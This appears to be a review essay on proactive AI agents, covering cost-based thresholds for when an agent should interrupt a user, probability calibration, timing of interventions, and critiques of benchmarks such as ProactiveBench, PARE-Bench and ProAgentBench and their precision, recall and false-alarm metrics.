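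An agent needs a separate threshold for each kind of action, because the probability of a mistake doesn't indicate how easily a person can undo it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person. The two mistakes may be equally likely, but only the first is easy to undo.

Some actions should require the user's permission, however likely it is that the user wants them. If the agent only weighed a lack of permission against an action's expected benefit, a large enough benefit could always outweigh it. Tang and colleagues therefore make permission a hard limit, so the agent rules out every action the user has not authorised before comparing the rest. It may ask for permission, but it may not infer it from the user's behaviour. Claude Duet has a limit of this kind on payments, since it must show the user a payment and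 wait for permission.

### A threshold that depends on need

Horvitz's calculation uses one probability, that the user has a particular goal. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses two: the chance that the person needs help (p_need) and the chance that they would accept it if offered (p_accept). The two can differ widely. For example, someone struggling with a crossword may need help but refuse it.

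The rule has two costs. C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, which here means an offer that the person rejects. C_FN is the cost of a missed need, or false negative. If the agent steps in, it pays only when the person rejects the offer:

Expected cost of stepping in = (1 − p_accept) × C_FA

If it stays silent, it pays only when the person needed help and would have accepted it:

Expected cost of silence = p_accept × p_need × C_FN

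The agent should step in when doing so costs no more than silence, so when (1 − p_accept) × C_FA ≤ p_accept × p_need × C_FN. Adding p_accept × C_FA to both sides gives C_FA ≤ p_accept × (C_FA + p_need × C_FN). Dividing by the bracket gives the rule:

**Step in if p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)**

Suppose rain is coming and an agent is deciding whether to warn a man who may have laundry on the line. Wet laundry would bother him twice as much as a pointless message, so the message counts as 1 unit of harm and the wet laundry as 2.

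| Situation | C_FA | C_FN | p_need | Required chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The washing may be out | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| It is almost certainly out | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| It may be out, but he is giving a talk | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The more certain an agent is that the user needs help, the less sure it has to be that the user will welcome its message. It has to be surer of this when the interruption would be more disruptive.

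The derivation makes two simplifications. It multiplies p_need by p_accept as if they were independent, although people are more likely to accept help they need. It also assigns no penalty to an offer that the person accepts but did not need. If the man reads an unneeded weather summary every morning out of politeness, none of those summaries counts as a false alarm. In one of PRISM's experiments, Fu and colleagues ignored need and used only the chance of acceptance, and 62.5% of the interventions were false alarms. They explain that people often accept suggestions that are helpful but badly timed.

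### How well PRISM worked

Fu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate both probabilities. They took its 1,800 training examples from the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, keeping those with the most accurate estimates. They tested the trained model on 233 clips of user activity from ProactiveBench, a benchmark that covers coding, writing and daily life. Three language models voted on whether each intervention was warranted.

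PRISM had a recall of 98.9% and a precision of 77.1%, so about 23% of its interventions were false alarms, compared with 28% for DeepSeek-R1 and 52% for GPT-4o. Human judges put the figure at 26% for PRISM and 30% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper emphasizes a 20-point improvement in F1 score over an older model built for the same benchmark, but PRISM's lead over DeepSeek-R1 was 3.3 points.

The commercial models in this comparison date from 2024. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark and found that 41% of GPT-5.4's suggestions and 34% of Claude Opus 4.7's were false alarms. They used a different judge, so their figures aren't directly comparable with PRISM's, but PRISM's lead over current models is probably smaller than its lead over GPT-4o.

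PRISM also saves computing time by reasoning about a case again, at greater length, only when the first estimate of p_accept falls within 0.1 of the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. This second pass raised the F1 score from 83.1% to 88.2%, while the 95th-percentile response time rose only from 176 to 196 milliseconds. Reasoning at length about every case took 312 milliseconds and scored slightly lower, at 86.8%.

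It is harder to tell how much of the success is due to the rule. An appendix gives a different formula for the threshold in PRISM's code, C_FN × p_need / (C_FA + C_FN × p_need), and states that all reported results use it. This formula wrongly raises the threshold as need increases. In the washing example, near-certain need would raise the required chance of acceptance from 0.50 to 0.64, and the man's talk would lower it to 0.25. Yet when Fu and colleagues increased the penalty for false alarms, their system became more cautious, as the derived rule predicts. The paper doesn't make clear which formula produced which result, so the derivation is more reliable than the experiment meant to support it.

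### When 70% does not mean 70%

The rule relies on the agent's probability estimates, so it works only if they are about right. An agent is *calibrated* if its estimates match how often help is needed. For example, when it estimates a 70% chance that help is needed, help should be needed about 70% of the time. An agent can be good at ranking moments by how likely help is to be needed and still be badly calibrated, for example if it estimates 95% when the true figure is 70%. In the lunch example, that error would make it create appointments when it should have asked.

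A common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into groups, such as all those between 60% and 70%, and compare the average prediction in each group with how often the event occurred. The error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more. Before correction, PRISM's error was 21.5 percentage points for its predictions of need and 13.2 for its predictions of acceptance.

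Fu and colleagues reduced these errors to 12.2 and 7.4 points with temperature scaling. This method divides the model's raw score by a constant, the temperature, before converting it into a probability. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. PRISM needed temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, so its original probabilities had been too close to 50%. Liu and colleagues built a small model that decides when to call on a language model. The small model was far too confident, and their temperature of about 3.3 lowers a probability of 95% to 71%.

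PRISM's moving threshold seems to work poorly without calibration. Fu and colleagues tested it on the Qwen3-8B model before any special training, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 did better, with an F1 score of 80.7% against 70.3%. They attribute this to unreliable estimates of need, which moved the threshold to the wrong places. That is plausible, but the reversed formula would have a similar effect if the code used it here. They also say the moving threshold does better once the probabilities are calibrated, but they report no ablation that tests a fixed threshold on the calibrated model.

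One reply to this objection is that calibration does not have to be perfect. Near a threshold, the options are worth almost the same, so a small error does little harm. If the true chance that the user wants the lunch appointment is 30% and the agent estimates 20%, it stays silent when it should have asked, but silence is worth only 0.04 less than asking on the scale from 0 to 1. PRISM's test results are consistent with this. Moderate changes to its calibration altered between 4% and 18% of its decisions, but its F1 score stayed above 82%. Performance dropped sharply only at extreme settings, one of which reduced recall to 37%.

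Keeping an agent calibrated in use is harder. Liu and colleagues fitted their correction on data in which help was needed in 55% of the moments, and tested it on data in which help was needed in about 34%. The correction reduced the calibration error only from 0.34 to 0.23. Even then, the Brier score was 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always predicting a 50% chance that help is needed. The share of such moments in an ordinary day is probably much lower, so an agent calibrated on a benchmark will tend to overestimate how often people need it.

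An agent could recalibrate itself from people's reactions, but, as Tang and colleagues point out, an agent that stays silent does not find out whether help was needed. If it learns only from accepted and rejected offers, it will come to favour moments when people readily say yes and overlook other people who would have benefited. LookOut partly solved this by recording a message as one that called for scheduling if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it, even if LookOut had stayed silent. This works when people solve the problem themselves where the agent can observe it, but not when a parent never discovers that her flight has moved.

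### What does an interruption cost?

The harms of unwanted help and missed needs are harder to estimate than the probabilities. Nobody can measure the harm of an unwanted message on the same scale as a missed train, and that harm changes during the day. Fu and colleagues assume that the harms are constant and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Missing a need does more harm as a deadline approaches, and a false alarm does less when someone is visibly stuck.

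The agent needs only the ratio of the two costs, because dividing the top and bottom of the formula by C_FA leaves only that ratio. It represents how many pointless interruptions the person would tolerate to avoid one missed need. People can estimate this roughly, and a rough estimate may be enough. When Fu and colleagues varied the ratio from four interruptions per missed need to slightly less than one, the share of false alarms fell from 29.6% to 23.2% and recall fell from 100% to 89.6%, while the F1 score stayed close to 84%. On an ordinary day with few real needs, the same settings could produce very different results.

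LookOut let people set the values or choose the thresholds for asking and acting directly. Choosing a threshold of 80% implicitly states how bad someone considers unwanted help compared with missed help. These settings can differ from person to person, but they reflect changes from one moment to the next only if the user keeps adjusting them.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) avoids some of the guesswork by limiting how many times an agent may seek the user's input in a session after the initial request, whether to clarify something, confirm it or get a response to a suggestion. Within the limit, the agent maximises its reward for the task minus λ times the demand on the user's attention, where λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that demand. The user still has to choose λ, but the limit caps interruptions even if λ is badly wrong. However, an agent that reaches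 the limit early in a session can't ask an important question later.

### Now or later

An agent that stays silent now can still speak in ten minutes, so Tang and colleagues count the chance to learn more and step in later as part of the value of silence. If the parent is in a client meeting on Tuesday afternoon, waiting until it ends to tell her about the flight has almost no downside, but waiting is much worse if the last seat on the earlier flight is about to sell. She is equally likely to need the information in both cases, so a fixed threshold on need can give the wrong answer.

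Horvitz had already studied this on a scale of seconds. People need to read an email before they can judge an offer to schedule something from it. He recorded how long they spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that this delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut adjusted its wait to the length of the message, and could learn an individual user's pace.

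*ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from a single right moment to a window. Its agent follows a conversation between a professional and a client, and proposes actions in the professional's software. Suppose a caller gives her order number, describes a broken kettle and then talks about delivery times. The agent could reasonably start the return at any of several points. A test with only one correct moment would mark it wrong for acting two remarks early, and training on exact moments teaches an agent to copy those moments instead of recognising when an action has become useful.

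A language model marked the windows in 7,042 customer-support conversations and 968 mortgage consultations after reading each one to the end. Reading the whole conversation lets it find actions that would have helped earlier, but it may also mark an action as ready before anyone in the conversation could have known it was. Ding and colleagues then trained a Qwen2.5-14B model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various responses and receives rewards for better ones. The rewards depended on how well the model's actions matched the marked ones and how a language model judged their timing.

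The most relevant of the three timing measures are proactive timing and the fault trigger rate. Proactive timing is the share of proposed actions that come no later than the end of their window. It counts even actions that come far too early as successes, so it means little without the fault trigger rate, which is the share of actions declared ready that fall outside the marked windows. On the customer-support conversations, the version of ProActor with the best timing scored 25.2% for proactive timing, against 20.2% for GPT-5.1 without explicit reasoning, but its fault trigger rate was 10.9%, against 4.6% for GPT-5.1. On the mortgage consultations, another version of ProActor scored 8.5% for proactive timing with a fault trigger rate of 3.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning scored 7.6% with a fault trigger rate of 0.01%.

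Ding and colleagues also found that explicit reasoning generally worsened timing, by about 10%, which they describe as hesitation. When GPT-5.1 reasoned first on the customer-support conversations, its timing score fell from 20.2% to 16.4%, but its fault trigger rate fell proportionally much more, from 4.6% to 1.7%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a late or mistaken action would do. It is probably better to open a customer's file early, but most clients would prefer an agent to hesitate before submitting a mortgage application. ProActor only proposed actions in recorded conversations, so nobody experienced the early help or the faulty triggers.

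### Noticing that a step is finished

Some timing decisions look much simpler. When someone follows instructions to assemble a badge, for example, the assistant only has to give the next instruction when the current step is done. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study co-written by Horvitz, tested whether current models can do this.

They used recordings of people who wore mixed-reality headsets while making badges, notebooks, drinks and other things. The original assistant was reactive, so people had to tell it when they were ready. Two of the researchers marked the periods when each step was correctly complete, judging by the state of the objects rather than the person's movements. If the instructions called for a Boston shaker and someone put the mint in a different kind, the step never counted as complete. This left 1,179 steps for the test,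 which lasted from three seconds to almost eight minutes.

In most of the tests, the model had to answer once a second whether the step was done, using combinations of dialogue, camera images and video. In a "dynamic" version, the model estimated how much longer the person needed, waited that long, and checked again with new images and dialogue. The baseline used no model and moved on after the time an expert had taken.

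The main measures were how often the assistant would have moved on from a step the user had not completed correctly, and how much of the avoidable waiting it would have saved. For example, if a badge part is in place for ten seconds before the user asks for the next step, and the assistant would have spoken after 1.5 seconds, it would have saved 85% of the wait.

| Method | Moved on wrongly (share of steps) | Avoidable waiting saved |
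|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Expert's time plus 10 seconds | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4, one image every second | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video every second | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, dynamic | 11.0% | 31.9% |

Few of the methods outperformed the expert's clock. Gemini 3.1 Pro with video had the highest accuracy on individual questions, at 82.6%, but it would have moved on wrongly in almost half of the steps because the assistant acts on the first "yes". If a model wrongly answers "yes" just 2% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" in 30 seconds is 45%. Any agent that keeps checking whether to step in has this problem, which tests of isolated moments will not reveal.

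The dynamic version gives Gemini fewer chances to make such an error, which probably helps explain its much better balance. Fewer checks are not enough, though, because GPT-5.1 moved on wrongly in 48.8% of the steps with the same method. An agent can also wait for two or three "yes" answers in a row, which can reduce false alarms but saves less time. The study left out slower reasoning models, which might judge the scene better but could not easily answer every second.

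Andrist and colleagues considered these error rates too high for a useful trial with live users. They suggest that an assistant could act only when several signals agree, such as the image, the elapsed time and the person's silence. It could also ask "are you ready?", which is Horvitz's middle option. Someone with both hands busy at a coffee machine can answer in one word, but on a step that lasts three seconds, the question may take longer than the wait it was meant to prevent.

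## How is anticipation accuracy measured?

A proactive agent's help is harder to check than a reactive assistant's answer because researchers have no question to compare it with, and so no given right answer. Andrist and colleagues could look at the table to see whether a badge was finished, but most needs leave no visible evidence like this.

Suppose an agent offers on Sunday to order flowers for a man's mother, whose birthday is on Thursday. He needs the offer if he has forgotten the date, but it is a false alarm if he has already bought her a present. The agent's log looks the same in both cases, so researchers need a *ground truth*, an answer they treat as correct, to score the offer.

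### Where the right answers come from

One way to measure accuracy is to show people an agent's offer of help and ask whether they would accept it. This tests what the agent proposed, including the wording. But the people are usually annotators reading about someone else's situation. The offer doesn't interrupt them, while the actual user may be busy putting children to bed. Annotators also mostly judge offers that some agent has made, so their labels provide less information about needs that every agent overlooked.

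Researchers can also measure accuracy against what people later ask for. In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded people working at their computers and treated each moment they turned to an AI tool as a moment of need. The users' own behaviour supplies the label, so nobody has to guess. However, people ask only about problems they have noticed and think an AI can solve. If the man forgets the birthday, he requests nothing, and an agent's reminder is counted as a false alarm. The record therefore leaves out many of the needs for which a proactive agent would be most useful.

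A third approach is to write a simulated user's needs in advance. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) introduces ProActEval, a set of 200 scenarios in which the user has an ordered list of needs. Some needs are labelled with the earlier needs that make them predictable. For example, a traveller who has asked about visa rules might next want to know how long an application takes. Researchers therefore know every need, including those the agent misses. The drawback is that whoever writes a need also writes the clues to it, so the needs follow from the clues more neatly than they do in real life.

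*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by deriving needs from the history of a simulated company. Its software generates employees, projects and dated events, and computes from these what each employee still has to do. The agent lists the tasks it has found for one employee on one day. A task counts as found only if the agent cites the record that contains the request. Hidden labels on the messages, calendar entries and files identify the agent's mistakes, such as treating a colleague's job or an already answered request as open. The marking uses no language model, which makes this the most objective of these methods. It is also narrow, because every need has a request on file, usually from a colleague, which excludes needs like the man's need to remember his mother's birthday.

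Finally, researchers can ask experts to judge each response, as Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *HALO*. An expert can check what the agent read and whether it had permission to act, which a busy user probably wouldn't. But the expert may not judge the response as the user would. In HALO, each response received one verdict, and the annotators had similar backgrounds, so a borderline case could depend on one person's taste. Experts also disagree. Before the test, pairs of reviewers checked HALO's 400 scenarios for plausibility, timing and evidence, and they disagreed on whether to approve 41% of them.

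### ProactiveBench

The usual starting point is ProactiveBench, which Lu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Proactive Agent*, a paper first posted in October 2024 and published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. ProactiveBench's test set has 233 events from real users' computers. Monitoring software recorded keystrokes, mouse movements, web pages and programs, and a language model turned the records into sentences describing events, such as the user opening a new browser tab. After each event, the agent either proposes a task or stays silent. For training, Lu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to simulate 6,790 events in 136 scenarios from coding, writing and daily life.

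Nine language models suggested tasks, and five suggestions were kept per event. To find out which ones people would accept, three annotators marked each suggestion "accept" or "reject", or chose "reject all" if they thought the events called for no help, and the majority decided. The annotators were computer science students, and they agreed about 92% of the time.

People cannot label every new agent's proposals, so Lu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1-8B to imitate human annotators. This *reward model* predicts whether a person would accept a proposal or agree that silence was right. It matched the annotators' majority in 110 of 120 test cases. The published rates imply that all ten errors concerned silence. In six, the model labeled silence as correct when the annotators thought the user needed help. Its labels for offers are therefore more reliable than its count of missed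 needs.

The headline result is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. The best model, a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, had a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.78%. Their ordinary average is about 75%, but the F1 score is 66.47%. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, had an F1 score of 64.60%.

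ProactiveBench also reports a "false-alarm" rate, which was 50.22% for the best model. This is the share of offers that the judge rejected, so it is just 100% minus precision. The usual false-positive rate has a different denominator, the moments when the user needed no help, and measures how often the agent spoke anyway.

The difference can change which of two agents scores higher. Lu and colleagues published only percentages, but the counts below reproduce them. The counts add up to 227, so six of the 233 events were probably not scored.

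| | Fine-tuned Qwen2-7B | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted offers | 111 | 25 |
| Rejected offers | 112 | 42 |
| Right silences | 4 | 94 |
| Missed needs | 0 | 66 |
| ProactiveBench "false-alarm" rate | 50% | 63% |
| Usual false-positive rate | 97% | 31% |
| F1 | 66.5% | 31.6% |

By ProactiveBench's measure, Claude 3 Sonnet raised more false alarms than Qwen2-7B, although it made 42 unwanted offers and Qwen2-7B made 112. Claude also missed many needs, so it was hardly a good assistant either. But the study's best-scoring model stayed silent only four times. If it had made offers those four times too, and the judge had rejected all four, its F1 score would still have been 65.7%.

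The two columns also contain different numbers of needs, 111 and 91, for the same events. In ProactiveBench's formulas, an accepted offer counts as a met need, and silence counts as a missed need if the judge labels the user as wanting help. A rejected offer counts only as a false alarm, even if the person needed a different kind of help. An agent that offers help at every event therefore has a recall of 100% if the judge accepts at least one offer.

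Lu and colleagues also let models propose up to three tasks at a time and counted the attempt as a success if the judge accepted any of them. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 64.60% to 77.72%, but the score does not account for the effort a user would spend reading up to three suggestions each time.

### Rare needs

Even the usual false-positive rate can make an agent look better than it is, because users need no help at most moments in a day. Suppose an agent could step in at 200 moments in a day, and the user needs help at 10 of them. An agent with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would catch 9 of the 10 needs but also raise 19 false alarms at the other 190 moments. Only 9 of its 28 interventions would be warranted, so its precision would be 32%.

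How common needs are is called the *base rate*, and here it is 5%. The same agent looks very different at other base rates:

| Moments with a need, out of 200 | Warranted interventions | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 82% |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | 32% | 47% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 8% | 15% |

At a base rate of 5%, an agent that catches 9 needs can raise only 2.25 false alarms if it is to reach 80% precision. Across the 190 cases where no help is needed, that is a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. The agent would have to cut its false-positive rate by a factor of more than eight without missing any more needs.

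The required false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a moment. Liu and colleagues point out that a released demonstration of the ProactiveBench agent checks the user's activity every 15 seconds by default. If each check counts as a moment, an eight-hour day has 1,920. If the day still contains ten needs, a false-positive rate of 1.2% produces about 23 false alarms, and 80% precision requires a rate near 0.12%. False alarms per day would be easier to compare and more meaningful to users.

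Needs come up far more often in many test sets than in a normal day, since researchers would otherwise have to label thousands of uneventful moments. In ProAgentBench, about a quarter of the recorded events involved an AI tool, but judging by the published scores, half of the test moments do, which raises precision. Tang and colleagues also made the test harder by choosing moments without a request that resembled those with one. Because these choices push scores in opposite directions, the same models could score higher or lower in daily use.

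Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* how a high base rate distorts the F1 score. Their test of phone assistants has 315 moments, of which 215 (68%) call for a suggestion. An agent that always makes a suggestion gets an F1 score of 81.1% without any judgement. They therefore use two other measures. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of moments without a need at which the agent stays silent, so an agent that always speaks scores 50%. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* is the correlation between the agent's decisions to speak and the actual needs, and it is zero for an agent that cannot distinguish the two kinds of moment.

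Both measures give a low score to an agent that always speaks, but balanced accuracy doesn't account for how rare needs are. The agent with 19 false alarms for every 9 good interventions has a balanced accuracy of 90% but a correlation of 0.50. Zhang and colleagues' system, running on Qwen3-VL-8B, had a precision of 82.6% and a balanced accuracy of 71.8%. Together with the base rate, these figures imply a recall of about 80% and a false-positive rate of about 36%. On a day with 10 needs in 200 moments, a system with the same error rates would make 8 good suggestions and raise 69 false alarms, so its precision would drop to about 10%.

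### A simulated user who can refuse

Recorded events stay the same whatever an agent does. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this the main weakness of earlier tests, because an assistant's actions change what its user does next. They built PARE-Bench, which has 143 scenarios in which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant.

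The simulated user and the assistant share a simulated phone with nine everyday apps, including email, calendar, shopping and taxis. The apps are *stateful*, meaning they keep track of what has happened and offer different actions on different screens. To send a message, the simulated user has to open the app, find the conversation, open it and write. The assistant can send the message with a single command, but needs the user's approval first. It also receives each notification in full, while the user gets only a shortened preview, as on a real phone.

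Suppose the user has a half-finished shopping list, and a roommate texts that they are out of soap. The user model is given a goal, which the assistant has to infer. In each turn, the user model acts first. The assistant can then look through the apps, and either waits or proposes something, such as adding soap to the list. The user model has instructions to reject vague or mistaken proposals. If it accepts one, the assistant carries out the task. A run lasts up to ten turns, and at the end software checks whether the apps are in the right state.

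Nathani and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5-mini as the user, and ran every scenario four times.

| Assistant | Success rate | Succeeded in all four runs | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
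| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

The acceptance rate is the closest of these figures to precision. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded equally often, but Claude interrupted less and the user accepted a larger share of its proposals, so it was probably the better assistant. The success rate also depends on how well a model operates the apps. Qwen 3 4B made acceptable proposals almost as often as Gemini 3 Flash but succeeded less than half as often, so most of its failures came after the user had accepted a proposal.

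In the simulation, the user sometimes neither accepted nor rejected a proposal and went to look for more information instead. For example, if the assistant proposes scheduling a meeting as soon as an email mentioning it arrives, the user has seen only the preview and opens the email first. Nathani and colleagues treat this as a sign that the assistant spoke too early. Users responded this way to 17.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals, 23.4% of GPT-5's and 74.7% of Gemma's. In most of these cases, the run reached its turn limit before the user decided, so some of the proposals might still have been welcome.

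The simulated user's strictness depends on which model plays it. On a subset of 50 scenarios, GPT-5-mini accepted 79.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals, but Claude accepted only 49.5% when it played the user. The same change of user lowered the acceptance rate for GPT-5's proposals further, from 70.7% to 34.7%. The order of the assistants is only roughly stable across user models, although Nathani and colleagues conclude that it stays the same. With GPT-5-mini as the user, Claude had the highest success rate, at 45.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 35.0%. With Qwen 3 4B as the user, Gemini led Claude by 44.5% to 36.5%. An acceptance rate from PARE-Bench is therefore useful for a rough comparison of assistants, but it doesn't predict how many proposals a person would accept.

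Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users never get tired and all trust an assistant equally. Every scenario gives the user a goal that the assistant can help with. The researchers added irrelevant notifications in some runs, but they never tested an assistant over a whole day when the right response was to do nothing.

### Welcome help that nobody labelled

A false alarm in a test may be help that the person would have liked, such as the reminders to stand up in the ProAgent study. If 5 of the 19 false alarms in the example with 28 interventions were welcome, precision would rise from 32% to 50%. Recall would become uncertain, because the person probably had other unlabelled needs while the agent was silent, and nobody knows how many.

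Part of the problem is that people often don't need help but wouldn't mind it. When Liu and colleagues gave ProactiveBench's reward model an empty suggestion at every test event, it accepted silence at about 66% of them. Their published scores imply that it also accepted offers from Claude Opus 4.7, working with their trigger, at roughly 55% of events. The reward model therefore accepted both silence and an offer at at least a fifth of the events. A test that allows only one right answer counts one of the two as an error. This may also be why the score hardly rewards restraint. When Liu and colleagues removed the trigger and called the language model at every event, the average F1 score across 14 models dropped by only 3.2 points.

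### Language models as judges

Most of these tests rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores responses in place of a person. A judge that hasn't been trained for the task can be almost useless. When Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 120 cases, it approved 119, including every unwanted offer and all but one of the cases where the agent stayed silent when the person needed help. Such a judge would give the agent with 19 false alarms a precision of 100%.

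Later judges are better. Fu and colleagues used a different judge and also had human experts score PRISM. The experts gave it an F1 score of 84.9%, close to the judge's 86.6%. The judge and the experts could still have disagreed on individual events, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots notice unstated needs in conversation, compared individual verdicts. Agreement between its judge, GPT-5.4, and human raters was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and considered values just above 0.67 good enough only for tentative ones. LLM judges' verdicts also differed from people's in Proactivity-Gym, a simulation that covers several days.

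Scores from different judges are hard to compare. PRISM leads the older ProactiveBench model by 20 points, but some of that lead may come from a change of judge. The older model's score, 66.47%, is identical to the one Lu and colleagues published, so it almost certainly comes from the old reward model. Comparisons between different tests are even less reliable. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025), a survey of assistants that see through a wearer's camera, leaves out a joint table of results because each system used its own dataset.

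### One moment at a time

Most tests present an agent with isolated moments and a short history, whereas a real agent accumulates memories for months. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) analyses agents that compare the current moment with everything in their memory to decide whether a reminder is due. Each comparison could produce a false match. If the chance of that is 0.1% and the comparisons are independent, an agent with 100 memories has a 9.5% chance of at least one false match at any moment, and one with 1,000 memories has a 63% chance. The agent can keep its false alarms constant as its memory grows by requiring a closer match, but it then misses more reminders that are due. A test that gives an agent only a few memories will therefore overestimate how well the agent does after a year of use.

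Testing isolated moments also misses how one interruption affects the next. HALO resets the simulated apps before each moment it tests, so an agent's earlier interventions have no consequences, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to longer use. An annotator who judges the flower offer by itself may well accept it, but the man may have received 27 other messages that day and may have muted the agent by Sunday evening. If someone's needs are spread evenly over the day and they mute the agent halfway through, a recall of 90% becomes 45%, although testing each moment separately would still give 90%.

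## How accurate are current agents, and which way do they err?

In tests published in 2026, the best agents got between about a quarter and three quarters of cases right, depending on what the researchers counted as a case. Agents that could stay silent mostly erred by speaking too early or doing too much, while agents already working on a request mostly erred by doing what the person asked and missing what else the person needed.

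The results probably lag behind the newest models. None of the tests below included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest public models at the end of 2026. The most recent test, HALO (October 2026), included Claude Opus 5.5, the model that runs Claude Duet.

### Does the person need help now?

ProAgentBench, from February 2026, draws on more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. Tang and colleagues gave each model the last five minutes of a person's activity and checked whether it could pick out the moments when the person turned to an AI tool. Without extra training, the six models' accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 64.4%, depending on the instructions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did best.

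Even these modest scores are close to what an agent would get by always doing the same thing. About half of the test moments seem to contain a need, so an agent that always stayed silent would be right about 50% of the time, and so would one that always stepped in. GPT-4o-mini was right 54.9% of the time and Qwen3-VL-Plus 53.0%. An agent that always stepped in would get an F1 score of 66.7%, and the six models scored between 66.1% and 69.7%.

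Most of the models got those scores by stepping in nearly every time. The table shows the share of needs each model caught and its false-positive rate, which is the share of moments without a need when it stepped in. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Needs caught: direct answer / step by step | False-positive rate: direct answer / step by step |
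|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% / 99.5% | 86% / 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% / 86.6% | 52% / 72% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 85.7% / 99.0% | 71% / 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 93.4% / 72.5% | 75% / 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 97.0% / 61.3% | 91% / 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% / 17.1% | 91% / 35% |

The second figure in each pair comes from runs where the model had to reason step by step before answering. Tang and colleagues give an example of how this can produce a false alarm. A user had several browser tabs open, one about Google's Gemini. The model's direct answer, that the user needed no help, was correct. When it reasoned first, it wrote that so many tabs might cause information overload and that the user might want to compare pages, and concluded that the user needed help.

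The instructions made this kind of mistake likely. The model had to describe what the user was doing, then analyse what problems the user might encounter, and only then judge whether the user needed help. Almost any activity could lead to some problem, so a model that has to look for problems first will usually find one.

Reasoning caused more false alarms in only three of the six models. With reasoning, the other three, all Qwen models, raised far fewer false alarms but missed many more needs. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning amplifies a model's existing tendency, but this doesn't fit Qwen3-VL-8B. Without reasoning, that model spoke at nearly every moment, yet with reasoning it missed 83% of the needs.

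Reasoning probably didn't improve GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3.2, although their F1 scores both rose to 71.3% with it. Judging from the published scores, users needed help in about 55% and 56% of the moments in those two runs instead of half, perhaps because some answers were unusable. An agent that always stepped in would score about 71% and 72% on such sets.

What a model reasons about may matter more than whether it reasons. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested eight models and set-ups on updating a person's calendar from their chats. After each batch of messages, the agent could add, change or delete events, or leave the calendar alone. An agent that never changed the calendar would miss every necessary change, while one that always changed it would do so even when no change was needed.

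DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the calendar after 96.5% of the batches that called for no change, and did nothing after 21.9% of those that did call for one. It was more likely to act when no change was needed than when one was. Li and colleagues then told the model to consider first whether any response was necessary. According to their results table, needless changes fell to 26.5% and missed ones to 8.5%, although their text puts needless changes at 40.8%. On either figure, thinking about whether to act helped much more than thinking about what might go wrong. Without this instruction, GPT-5.1 made needless changes after 24.0% of the batches that called for no change, while people who did the same task made no needless changes.

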